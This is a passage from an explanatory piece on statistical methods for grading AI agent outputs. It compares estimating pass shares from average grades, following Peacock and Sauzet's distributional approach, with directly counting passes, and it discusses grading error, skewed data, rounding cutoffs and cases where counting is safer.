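| 80% | 4.0 | 3.3 | 66 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 62 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 53 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 27 |

For most pass shares, the saving is about a third. Except when half the outputs pass, this is smaller than the saving from comparing two protocols' average grades directly, because the experimenter must also estimate the spread of the grades.

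Peacock, Sauzet and colleagues (2012), in *Dichotomising continuous data while retaining statistical power using a distributional approach*, extended the idea to the difference between two groups. They recommend reporting the difference in averages and the difference in proportions, and calculating the second from the first so that it keeps the same precision.

Sauzet, Ofuya and Peacock (2015), in *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed*, apply this approach to birthweight. Babies averaged 3,452 grams for 983 non-smoking mothers and 3,267 grams for 494 smoking mothers. From the averages and the spread, they calculated that the share of babies under 2,500 grams was 2.5 percentage points higher among smoking mothers, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Simply counting the babies under that weight would have given a standard error of about 1 point, making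 the difference much harder to establish.

*A distributional approach to obtain adjusted comparisons of proportions* points out that the formula needs only the sample sizes, averages and standard deviations. If an oversight paper reports those numbers, readers who consider 4 too lenient for medical advice, for example, could estimate the pass share at their own cutoff without asking for the raw data.

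Grades also let an experimenter correct for grading error. An expert's errors spread the grades out, which pulls the pass share towards 50%. Suppose the true quality of the outputs averages 4.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the expert's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4. With a cutoff of 4, 79% of outputs are truly acceptable, but only 73% receive a passing grade, and counting verdicts gives the lower figure. Grading some outputs twice lets the experimenter estimate the error, remove its effect on the spread, and recover the 79%. METR's division by 0.68 is a cruder correction for the same kind of problem.

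### When counting is safer

The formula assumes a particular shape for the distribution of grades. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate is biased, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

Suppose 98% of an AI's specifications earn grades close to 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other 2% are empty files that get a 1. With a cutoff of 4, about 2.6% of the outputs fail. The empty files lower the average only slightly, but they more than double the standard deviation, so the formula gives a failure rate of 21%. Counting the failures would be far more accurate, even with a few dozen outputs. This error is realistic because agents sometimes leave files missing or unreadable.

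Sauzet and colleagues found that the normal formula tolerates small departures from a normal distribution. For skewed data, they offer a version based on a skewed curve, but the choice of curve can affect the conclusion. When they compared premature births among first-time mothers and other mothers, the normal formula, applied to transformed data, gave a difference of 1.9 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The skewed version gave 1.0 points, with an interval that included zero. They trust the second result because no transformation made the data properly normal. An experimenter who uses these methods should therefore name the curve in advance, for the same reason that the cutoff should be named in advance.

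When grades are whole points, the estimated pass share also depends on whether the cutoff allows for rounding. The experts' grades for the ten outputs in the first example average 3.3 with a standard deviation of 1.34, and half of them are 4 or higher. Putting *c* = 4 into the formula gives a pass share of 30%. But if an expert rounds to the nearest point, anything above 3.5 becomes a 4, and using *c* = 3.5 gives 44%. Ten outputs are too few to show which estimate is closest to the truth, but the 14-percentage-point difference between the two calculations comes entirely from the choice of *c*.

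The saving is greatest at very high pass shares, but the formula is also most fragile there. At a pass share of 99%, it estimates how often rare failures occur mostly from outputs that succeeded. If someone will use the result to decide whether an agent may act without supervision, the failures matter most, and it is better to look for them directly.

Counting is also the natural choice when no single number determines whether an output passes, as with FrontierCode's blockers and EverydayBench's minimum score on every component. An average can't show whether one component fell short.

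An experimenter who has recorded the grades can do both calculations and compare them. With 100 outputs and a pass share near 80%, the two estimates should differ by less than about 5 percentage points if the grades are normally distributed. If they differ by more, the experimenter should report the count.
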